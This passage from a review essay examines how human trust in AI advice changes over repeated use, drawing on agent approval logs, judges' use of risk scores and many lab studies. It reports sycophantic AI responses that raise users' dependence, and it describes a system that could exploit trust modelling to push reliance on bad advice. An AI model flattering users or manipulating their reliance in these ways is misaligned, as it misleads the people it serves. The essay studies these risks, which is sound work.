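Automatic approval could therefore have risen without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the other 800 never do. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second reach 750 sessions, the experienced users will include 80 who approve automatically and 120 who don't. The rate will have doubled from 20% to 40% only because cautious users were more likely to leave or use the agent less. Researchers could test this by checking the earliest sessions of people who later reached 750. If those people already approved automatically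 in 40% of sessions, experience didn't raise the rate.

The agent also improved, so a user's 750th session may have involved a better model than the first. A better model would warrant more freedom even from a user who had learned nothing about it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Either better models or more experienced staff could have reduced the interventions.

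Anthropic argues that agents' growing autonomy has causes besides better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which could mean that heavy users were gradually giving the agent more freedom. But Anthropic was also improving the product every day, which would also produce smooth growth. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users and a change in the kind of work both contributed, so a trend across all users may be weak evidence of how any one user's trust developed.

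Experienced users may also bring different tasks. In data on other agents that run on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. A programmer who moves from fixing single lines to building whole programs might therefore approve fewer individual actions without trusting the agent more. Anthropic notes that harder tasks could also explain the rise in interruptions, because they need more human input.

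Manual approval was also the default setting, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later learned how to turn it on. Their behaviour would change with experience, but not because their trust had grown.

Manual approval may also provide little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act, although they reject 39% of its plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task, and researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other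 requests.

A long run of harmless requests is some evidence that the next one will be harmless, so reading later ones less carefully is partly reasonable. But the command was dangerous enough that testers who read it should have stopped. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, if people stop reading requests after the first few dozen, an experienced user who turns approvals off loses less protection than it seems.

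This automated check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Since then, a session without manual approval may reflect Anthropic's default rather than the user's choice, so researchers can no longer treat it as a sign of trust.

### Years with a planning system

Employees often can't stop using a system, unlike most of the people in these studies. Kahr's dissertation includes interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), the conference paper about these interviews, reports that the experts clearly described the system's flaws but had still come to trust it. People can find it easier to rely on a system when they know which situations it handles badly.

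The system's inconsistent behaviour and frequent efforts to improve it disrupted this process by making the system harder for the experts to understand and control. The logistics experts faced a succession of changes, rather than the single update that workers had to adapt to in Bansal and colleagues' game, so what they had learned about one version might be out of date by the time they could use it.

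The experts also overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a system might give a late delivery to the nearest driver for the third evening in a row because this keeps the total distance shortest. A planner could be sure the calculation was right and still send someone else. In a laboratory experiment with a single right answer, this would count as under-reliance. Here the planner has a goal the system doesn't take into account, so overriding the system may be the better decision.

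An override rate in a workplace is therefore a poor measure of distrust. It could rise because the system becomes less accurate, staff become more confident, or drivers start complaining about their shifts. Interviews can reveal the reason, but they depend on people's memories. These experts were also still in the job, so the interviews may have missed colleagues who never came to trust the system.

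### Judges who returned to their old habits

In some workplaces, reliance on algorithmic advice has fallen over time. American courts use risk assessments to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, based on the defendant's record and circumstances. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these assessments in bail decisions. Over the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

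Judges had never followed the tool closely. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that if they had always accepted its recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the recommendation for these defendants about two thirds of the time. Stevenson's 13-point increase is larger partly because it measures release without bail, and some of the defendants released this way would previously have paid bail and gone free anyway.

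Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges sentencing people for serious crimes also appeared to use risk scores less over time. The judges did give longer sentences in response to higher scores and shorter ones in response to lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

None of these results shows that judges lost trust. Judges may never have trusted the recommendations much. They may have followed them at first because the law was new and people were watching, then returned to the methods they preferred when the pressure to comply eased.

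Feedback may also have reduced judges' reliance on the tool. When a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible and may reach the newspapers, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. This version of the hot stove effect would lower reliance over the years even if the tool's accuracy never changed. The published figures don't test this explanation, which would require comparing judges who had recently seen a released defendant reoffend with judges who had not.

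### Rising and falling reliance

Reliance increased with experience among Claude Code users and declined among judges. Part of this difference could come from who remains in the data. Programmers who dislike the agent can stop using it, and then they no longer appear among experienced users, whereas judges who dislike the risk score still have to decide bail cases, so their rejected recommendations stay in the data.

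The work also differs. Programmers can usually test an agent's code within minutes. A judge given a risk score still has to make the decision, with one more thing to consider, and the score's errors may take months to appear. Experiments with and without feedback suggest that programmers should be better than judges at learning how reliable their system is. Programmers also have a reason besides trust to keep using the agent, because it saves them effort.

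Long-term data are much less informative about how people react to individual answers. In the laboratory, trust settles over repeated use, and Anthropic expects its users' interruption rate to level off too. It may already be doing so, but too few users have enough sessions to be sure. It is also unclear whether a failure outweighs a success over months of use, as it does in laboratory trust ratings. Approval rates and release rates don't link each decision to the outcome of the previous advice. The gig-driver trial recorded daily outcomes, but its analysis gave every dollar above or below the estimate the same weight, so it could not show whether losses mattered more than gains.

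## How does a history of trust change the effect of the next piece of advice?

A user's past experience affects how often she follows the next piece of advice, but whether following it helps her depends on the advice. Suppose a learner driver gets 60% of theory questions right on her own. Her assistant used to be better than that, so she now follows it on 80% of questions. An update then lowers its accuracy to 40%. If she follows it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, and her own answers are no better or worse on the questions where she ignores it, her score will be

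0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

A friend who knows as much as the learner, but has become wary after seeing the assistant make mistakes, follows its advice on only 30% of questions and scores 54%. If the accuracies are reversed, the learner does better than her friend.

| Share of questions on which the user follows the system | User right 60%, system right 40% | User right 40%, system right 60% |
|---|---|---|
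| 80% | 44% | 56% |
| 30% | 54% | 46% |

In general, the score is

score = own accuracy + share followed × (system's accuracy − own accuracy)

If a system's accuracy differs from the user's by 20 percentage points, following its advice on another 10% of questions changes the user's score by two points. The same history of trust therefore raises the score when the system is more accurate than the user and lowers it when the system is less accurate.

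Real users reject wrong advice more often than right advice, but the difference may be too small to protect them. Suppose the questions have two options and the learner's errors are independent of the assistant's. If she is right 60% of the time and the assistant 40%, they disagree on 52 questions in 100, and the assistant is right on only 16 of those. To do as well as she would alone, she has to accept right advice at 2.25 times the rate she accepts wrong advice, for example 90% of the right and 40% of the wrong. If she accepted 82% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, the rates in the first conversations of Jones and colleagues' experiments, she would answer only about 52% of all the questions correctly.

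### Advice that changes the user's own judgement

The calculation treats the learner's own accuracy as fixed, but repeated advice can change it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people to look at 12 faces for half a second and decide whether they were more sad or more happy on average. The participants chose "more sad" for 53% of the displays, though the correct figure was 50%. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of new displays as more sad.

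Another 50 people did the task alone and then with the model for 300 trials. On each trial with the model, they gave a first answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers gradually came to show most of the model's bias. They first chose "more sad" for 49.9% of displays when working alone, 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials with the model and 61.4% in the last.

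Other groups saw answers from people instead of the model, or saw one kind of answer with the other kind's label.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed the source was | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | First answers of "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% in the last block |
| AI | a person | 17% | 55% in the last block |
| people | AI | 32% | 55% in the last block |
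| people | a person | 11% | 51% on average, no significant change |

The first two rows, which are the most relevant here, show that participants changed their minds about half as often when they thought the AI's answers came from a person, and their own judgement also shifted less. What people already think of a source can therefore alter both the immediate and the later effect of the same advice. However, participants' opinion of the source in this experiment came from a label rather than a track record, and each group had only 50 people.

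A second experiment came closer to testing the effect of a track record. Its 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Before seeing an algorithm's estimate, they decided how to split the weight between it and their own, so they could base the split only on the algorithm's earlier performance. Each participant completed 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors.

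Participants' own estimates leaned 2.7 points to the right while they worked with the biased algorithm, up from 0.6 points beforehand. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up experiments, each with 50 people who used only one algorithm for five blocks, both effects were larger and grew over time. Working with an accurate algorithm can therefore make people better at the task themselves, but these experiments do not show whether the improvement or the bias lasts.

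Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had changed their judgement by similar amounts. People who underestimate a system's influence have less reason to check whether their judgement has shifted.

Such a shift might also increase trust. When people receive no feedback, they tend to trust systems that agree with them. If a learner adopts her assistant's mistaken idea about who has priority at a junction, the two will agree on every junction question, and the assistant will seem more reliable. Glickman and Sharot's experiments do not test this effect on trust.

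### Errors that outlast the AI's help

Glickman and Sharot measured people's judgement while they were still using the AI, whereas Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured it after removing the AI. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease from tissue images by deciding whether most cells were dark or light. In the phase with AI advice, a simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was wrong on every image with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those images in two of the experiments, each with about 200 people.

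| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped using it. In the third experiment, their error rate did not fall significantly when they began working alone. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's bias (last row), although the researchers had expected it to. These participants got 7% of these images wrong on their own, then 37% wrong with the AI's help.

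The mistake also spread to new cases. In the second experiment, participants saw five images that had no correct answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had used the AI classified 58% of these images in the direction of its bias, while those who had always worked alone classified 43% that way.

The effect on overall accuracy was smaller than these figures because the AI was biased on only one kind of image. If a sixth of images are of that kind, as in the first phase of the second experiment, an extra 13 percentage points of errors on them lowers overall accuracy by about two points. A mistake confined to one group of patients could still seriously harm them.

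Vicente and Matute suggest that errors may persist because people need time to start paying full attention again, or because they have learned a new rule from the AI. If inattention were the cause, errors should fade as people work alone. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly between the first and second halves of the unassisted phase, which fits a learned rule better. The article describes the influence as long-term, but participants completed both phases in one session.

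It is unclear whether trust led participants to copy the AI's errors. In the first two experiments, participants who copied more errors also considered the AI more helpful and trusted medical AI more, but there was no such correlation in the third. Participants answered these questions after the task, so following the AI could have raised their trust. Noticing that the AI made errors did not reliably stop people from copying them, since 58% of the AI's users in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third said they had noticed some.

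The same researchers repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first of its three experiments, 59 students received no information about the AI's accuracy. They misclassified 29% of the critical images with its help and 19% afterwards, close to the 18% in the earlier work. They estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, and the true figure was 17%. Their estimate of its overall reliability was fairly accurate, but they could not tell from it which images to doubt. In the third experiment, even people who had read a warning about AI errors made more mistakes than those who worked without the AI.

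These participants all worked on an invented disease, and real clinicians have far more knowledge to weigh against a system's advice. However, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

### Good and misleading explanations

Most AI assistants now explain their answers, so a user's history with one also includes how convincing its explanations have been. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right, and 30 were wrong with misleading explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. They tended to trust the next answer more after a run of good explanations and less after a run of misleading ones.

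That result is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems, because the researchers defined the runs partly by participants' own trust ratings. They counted a misleading explanation as detected if the participant rated it 3 or less. Someone who gives low ratings throughout will produce long runs of "detected" explanations followed by another low rating, even if no explanation affects her later trust. The reported runs of good explanations are as long as ten, but each participant saw only ten good explanations, scattered at random among the 40. The longest runs almost certainly included misleading explanations that participants believed.

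A cleaner analysis compared trust in answers that followed a good explanation with trust in answers that followed a misleading one, and found almost no difference. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had based their rating on the current explanation, which limits how much the system's past performance could have affected the ratings. They were also rating individual answers, so their trust in the system could have changed more than those ratings show.

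### Trust in competence and changed decisions

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) linked trust to a decision. Its 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning flood defences and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts' risk estimates, and decided again. The researchers varied whether the assistant's tone was warm or neutral, and whether it related its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

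Between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Neither warmth nor personalisation had a detectable effect on these decisions. Participants who thought the assistant was more competent were more likely to end up rejecting the budget. Emotional trust, such as feeling comfortable relying on the assistant, did not significantly predict the decision.

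This fits the idea that people follow a system because they think it is good at the task, but the study covers only one interaction. It also measured trust after the final decision, and people who have just sided with an assistant may justify their choice by rating it as competent. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds just by thinking about the budget again.

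### Acting on personal advice

Decisions about a fictional budget have no real consequences for participants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether people act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives. They recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk with the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

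Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had no instructions to give advice. The 16-percentage-point difference is a better measure of what the advice sessions added than the 75.6% alone, although the two groups had received different kinds of suggestions. People may also say they followed advice when they did what they had already planned.

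More than 60% of participants reported following advice even when the researchers' automated rating classed it as high-stakes, and 62% reported following advice when they considered their problem very severe. The share who followed advice was 77.7% when the chatbot had access to personal information about them and 73.6% when it did not. After two to three weeks, participants' well-being was not detectably better than the control group's.

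An experiment with real money found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery and said how much of a £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with the language model GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

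Participants' high trust in the AI had little effect on their decisions, partly because the AI usually agreed with them. It endorsed what the participant was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Advice that agrees with a user's plan can't change her decision, however much she trusts the source.

A conversation that changes none of a user's decisions may still affect how she responds to later advice. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which overly agreeable AI responses increased people's trust in the system and their dependence on it. A user could therefore come to trust an assistant through such conversations, then follow it when it gives her bad advice.

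### What one-off persuasion experiments miss

Most persuasion experiments give people a single conversation with an unfamiliar system. Their results probably overstate the influence of an assistant people know well. Participants often have no knowledge of the topic and nothing to lose, as in the flood-defence experiment. Researchers also tell the AI which side to argue, while assistants in ordinary use tend to adapt to the user. For example, when Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversations where it suggested an amount to participants, it suggested about £37 on average.

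Regular users may also have seen the system fail and become harder to persuade, as people did after confirmed errors in Jones and colleagues' experiments. An experiment with newcomers could therefore overstate a system's influence on regular users who have learned where it goes wrong. Most of these experiments also measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, before people have had time to forget the arguments or ask someone else.

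The argument that one-off experiments understate influence is strongest for systems that repeatedly push people in the same direction. If Glickman and Sharot had stopped after the first 50 trials with the biased model, they would have found little change in people's own judgement. The shift of more than ten percentage points appeared only over the following blocks.

Trust can also grow with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had no personal information about the participant, one used summaries of earlier conversations and one used survey answers. In all three groups, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The increases were small. In the group without personalisation, willingness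 to take advice rose by about 0.08 points per session, or about 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth.

A study that ended after the first day would also have been misleading about personalisation. At first, participants using either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than those using the ordinary one. Willingness then rose faster in the group whose chatbot used survey answers, and the researchers estimate that about half of the gap had closed by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them. However, in the group with summaries, the chatbot had no summaries to use on the first day, so that group's early difference may have come from the chatbot's instructions.

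These ratings record what people said they would do, and the analysis includes only those who completed all five days. After the last session, participants also did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those without one. Everyone had used a chatbot for five days, so the task cannot show whether this had made them less critical.

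Experiments may also understate influence because they assign people to a system at random, so the participants include many who would never ask an AI for advice about their marriage or health. People who ask an assistant for such advice every week have chosen to do so, and they probably give its advice more weight than the average participant would.

How far small effects add up depends on how much of each one lasts until the next conversation. Suppose every conversation moves a user's opinion by two points in the same direction, and a share k of the total shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

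2 / (1 − k)

If each conversation shifts a user's opinion by two points and half of any shift survives until the next conversation, the total approaches four points. If 90% survives, it approaches 20. An experiment that measures opinions straight after one conversation finds a two-point shift in both cases. If it measures them again after a long break, it may find almost no shift, which would be correct for someone who had one conversation but wrong for someone who has one every day. This calculation overstates the total if later conversations have less effect, for instance because the user already largely agrees with the assistant.

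One-off experiments probably overstate the lasting effect of a single conversation and understate the effect of a system that favours the same views for months. To measure the second effect, researchers could randomly assign people to use an assistant for several weeks or not at all, then give everyone the same wrong advice. Asking them for their own judgement a month later, without the assistant, would show how much of its influence had lasted.

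## What keeps reliance in line with reliability over repeated use?

High trust helps a user only when the advice is better than her own judgement. So measures that only raise trust, such as an apology after an error, or only lower it, such as a general warning, can't keep reliance in line with reliability. A useful measure makes her follow more of the right advice or less of the wrong advice, and still does so after hundreds of decisions.

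Few studies check whether such effects last. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most researchers test an intervention in a single session and measure its effects immediately afterwards. Early results can mislead, as in the gig-driver trial, where showing a range of possible earnings raised trust at first but the advantage was gone after a week.

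Feedback on the correct answers helps people over a series of decisions, but in everyday use it often comes late or never, and it can be hard to interpret. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives the example of a job application, which can fail for many reasons besides bad advice.

### Help that depends on the user's current trust

Srinivasan and Thomason found in a preliminary study that doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust in the assistant was high and rejected more right ones when it was low. In their main experiments, they tried to reduce both kinds of error by using each trust rating, from 0 to 10, to decide what help the assistant showed participants with the next problem. The procedure was otherwise the same.

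When the trust rating was below 5, the assistant added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written these texts in advance. One group never got the extra text, one got it whenever they disagreed with the assistant, and one got it only when their trust was too low or too high. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Some laypeople used an assistant whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and others used an overconfident one.

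The table compares the group whose help depended on trust with the group that got no help. Each range covers three settings: doctors, laypeople with one assistant, and laypeople with the other.

| User's trust | Help | Reduction in the targeted error | Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | supporting explanation | under-reliance, 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
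| above 8 | counter-explanation | over-reliance, 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The largest improvements, 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, apply only to cases when users' trust was low or high. Over all disagreements with the assistant, the improvements were smaller. Total inappropriate reliance is also an unusual measure, because it adds the over-reliance rate to the under-reliance rate. A user who accepts 40% of wrong advice and rejects 40% of right advice has a total of 80%, although she makes the wrong choice only 40% of the time.

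A further test, in which 60 laypeople used the language model Llama 3.1 instead of a simulated assistant, gives exact baselines.

| User's trust | Measure | No help | Help that depends on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | right advice rejected | 65% | 44% |
| above 8 | wrong advice accepted | 56% | 42% |
| below 5 or above 8 | total inappropriate reliance | 84% | 68% |
| below 5 or above 8 | correct final decisions | 58% | 68% |

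Supporting explanations helped users of the overconfident assistant more than they helped the doctors or the laypeople with the well-calibrated assistant. Giving the same help at every disagreement was less effective and sometimes harmful. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate and increased under-reliance among laypeople who had low trust in the well-calibrated assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see so many misleading ones that they stop trusting explanations. This could be a problem in long-term use, because even an assistant that adapts would show an explanation almost every time to a user whose trust stays below 5.

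The researchers also tested delays on laypeople using the well-calibrated assistant. Making users with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice improved their decisions. Showing users with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared had little effect.

Comparing only moments of low or high trust can be misleading, because the help can itself change trust. If explanations win over mildly sceptical users, for example, the remaining low-trust moments will come mostly from the most sceptical ones. The comparison over all disagreements avoids this problem, so its smaller improvements are more credible. The trends were similar when the researchers first calculated rates for each user, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at low or high trust.

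The thresholds also don't depend on whether high trust is deserved. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with a user. A counter-explanation that lowers the user's acceptance of wrong advice by 14 percentage points prevents about three errors. If it also lowers her acceptance of right advice by four points, it causes about three new ones.

### Showing how uncertain the system is

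A system can also show its uncertainty on every case and let users decide how to respond. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested this with 30 pharmacists, who each checked 100 filled prescriptions with a pill-recognition model. The model recommended the right action 82 times. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities that the model had calculated for its prediction, in which a wide spread meant that the model was uncertain. After each prescription, the pharmacists learned the correct answer and rated their trust.

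Trust changed more from one prescription to the next among pharmacists who saw the histogram. Their trust rose more when the model correctly approved a drug and fell more when it approved a wrong one. It fell even when the model correctly rejected a wrong drug, probably because most histograms in those cases showed uncertainty. Final trust was higher with the histogram, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, and average trust over the session did not differ significantly.

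The histogram also lowered the autocorrelation of trust, which is the correlation between a person's rating and their earlier ones. The researchers conclude that the pharmacists relied less on previous trials and more on the information in the current one. They may be right, but autocorrelation doesn't measure calibration. Adding 20 points to all of a person's ratings leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, even if it turns well-calibrated trust into overtrust.

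Lower autocorrelation can even go with worse calibration. Suppose a system is right 82% of the time, and a user's trust moves a fixed share of the way towards 100 after each right answer and towards 0 after each wrong one. If the share is 5%, the correlation between neighbouring ratings is 0.95 and her trust typically stays within about six points of 82. If it is 50%, the correlation is 0.50, but her trust is typically about 22 points off. Careless use of the slider would also lower the correlation.

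Lower autocorrelation would be a good sign if the pharmacists trusted the wrong recommendations less. Their ratings can't show this, because the pharmacists gave them after learning the answer, but their decisions can. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports those decisions for the same 30 people. The error counts below follow from its published rates.

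| Help | Correct decisions | Wrong drugs approved per 100 prescriptions | Right drugs rejected per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.3% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| AI without histogram | 94.2% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| AI with histogram | 93.1% | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Pharmacists with the histogram followed 14% of wrong recommendations, compared with 19% without it. They also followed slightly fewer of the right ones, 95% instead of 97%. Most of the advice was right, so their overall accuracy was a little lower. The histogram may still be worth having, since giving a patient the wrong drug is usually worse than rechecking the right one.

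Lester and colleagues describe the histogram as a safeguard for cases in which the model approves a wrong drug. Pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected the drug in 25 of 30 such decisions (83%), and those who didn't see it rejected the drug in 23 of 30 (77%). But each pharmacist saw only two of these cases, so the groups differed by just two decisions.

Users may be able to learn how well a system's stated confidence predicts its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was right and received immediate feedback. Their judgements improved steadily over the trials, even when the AI was overconfident or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. This is better evidence of a benefit that builds up with use, but the benefit depended on feedback. If an update fixed the AI's confidence scores, users who kept correcting for the old ones could misjudge its accuracy.

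The system can also withhold advice on some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received advice on every question gradually engaged with it less, and that withholding some advice reduced this decline. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, the odds of accepting later advice were about 2.6 times as high when some advice had been withheld, but this effect was marginally significant. Non-experts did not benefit. The later advice was always appropriate, so the experiment couldn't show whether withholding advice would also lead experts to accept bad advice more often.

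### Accuracy records and checks with known answers

Showing users a record of how often the system has been right may help keep their reliance in line with its reliability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in each prediction did.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six aids for people answering 20 questions about meals for diabetics. One was a running record of how well the AI and the user had each done so far. Only 18 people used the record, and their improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.092), although the abstract describes it as significant. The paper also contradicts itself on trust. Its table shows a significant fall among users of the record, but the text reports that fall for people who answered reflective questions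 from the AI.

Information given only at the start seems to do little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) gave 418 people in the United Kingdom different introductions to an AI that assessed skin lesions. Some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the result. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions without seeing the correct answers. Only the warning about altered images had a fairly consistent effect on trust, and the researchers found no sign that trust became better calibrated with experience.

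Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from the AI's measured performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But this comparison exaggerates how much people learned from the cases. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off and people whose AI was right 80% of the time would be 10 points off, even though nobody had learned anything. The figures for the trust ratings themselves were much closer, at 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introduction.

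None of these experiments tested keeping a separate accuracy record for each task, so it remains only a recommendation. The case for it is strong, because participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues seemed to have little idea which tasks suited the AI. However, each record requires many checked answers. If an assistant gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower than 80%. With 100 answers, the margin is about eight points. Reaching that precision for ten kinds of work would take 1,000 checked answers, and an update to the assistant could make the records obsolete.

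Periodic checks with known answers test how well users spot errors, as well as how reliable the system is. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one, so noticing an error often did not lead them to change their own rating.

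This experiment shows that planted errors can measure vigilance, as did the dangerous command planted among Claude Code's requests, but not that regular checks would keep users vigilant for months. Planted errors could also distort what users learn. If a system errs in 2% of cases and its developer plants errors in another 8%, users will see an error rate of 10% and may come to trust the system too little. Telling them afterwards which errors were planted would at least give them the information to correct this.

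### Questions, effort and manipulation

An assistant that adapts to a user's trust has to find out how much the user trusts it, and asking may change that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust after every problem with people who did not. Those who gave ratings accepted 35% of wrong advice and rejected 41% of right advice, compared with 37% and 42% for the others. The questions had little visible effect on reliance within a session, but they may still have affected trust itself. Users might also stop answering carefully after months of the same question.

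Inferring trust from behaviour would avoid the questions, but the available methods are poor. The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of relevant moments it caught. No method scored above 0.5 for either low or high trust. A method with a score of 0.5 might miss half of the moments when help was needed, and half of its interventions might come at the wrong time.

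Users may also stop making the effort that a measure requires. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced over-reliance but were less popular than easier ones. In the Claude Code experiment, testers refused the dangerous command less often after dozens of harmless requests.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes one minute, catches 44% of errors and saves half an hour for each error it catches. The check saves time only if the system is wrong in more than about 8% of cases. A user whose system is wrong in 2% of cases would lose time by checking everything. But if an error would harm someone else, such as a patient, an employer may have good reason to require checks that its staff would rather skip.

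Showing advice only when it contradicts the user can save the user's attention in most cases, but it can also lower trust more when the advice is wrong. Kim, Rowell and colleagues tested this in their later study of 50 pharmacists. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a pharmacist, trust fell by about two points more if the advice appeared after the pharmacist's decision than if it had been visible from the start.

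The most serious objection is that a system could use information about users' trust to increase reliance even when its advice is bad. Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write a convincing argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A company that profits from frequent use could show such arguments to users who doubt the system and withhold counter-explanations from users who trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason reject this use and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Disclosure alone would not show whether the help is balanced, so an outside auditor would need to see how often the assistant encourages and discourages reliance, and how often its advice is right in each case.

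### What to measure after months of use

An organisation that introduces such a measure should record how often users follow right advice, override right advice, follow wrong advice and override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines these four rates for a single experiment. To calculate them, the organisation needs correct answers for a random sample of cases, because the cases users complain about will mostly be errors they noticed. For part of the sample, users should also answer before seeing the advice, so that the organisation can tell when the advice changed their minds.

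Errors may fall because the system has improved, so a drop in errors doesn't prove that the measure still works. An organisation could randomly assign half of its users to wait ten seconds before accepting advice.

| Month | Group | System's accuracy | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with the pause | 80% | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | without it | 80% | 65% | 130 |
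| 6 | with the pause | 90% | 70% | 70 |
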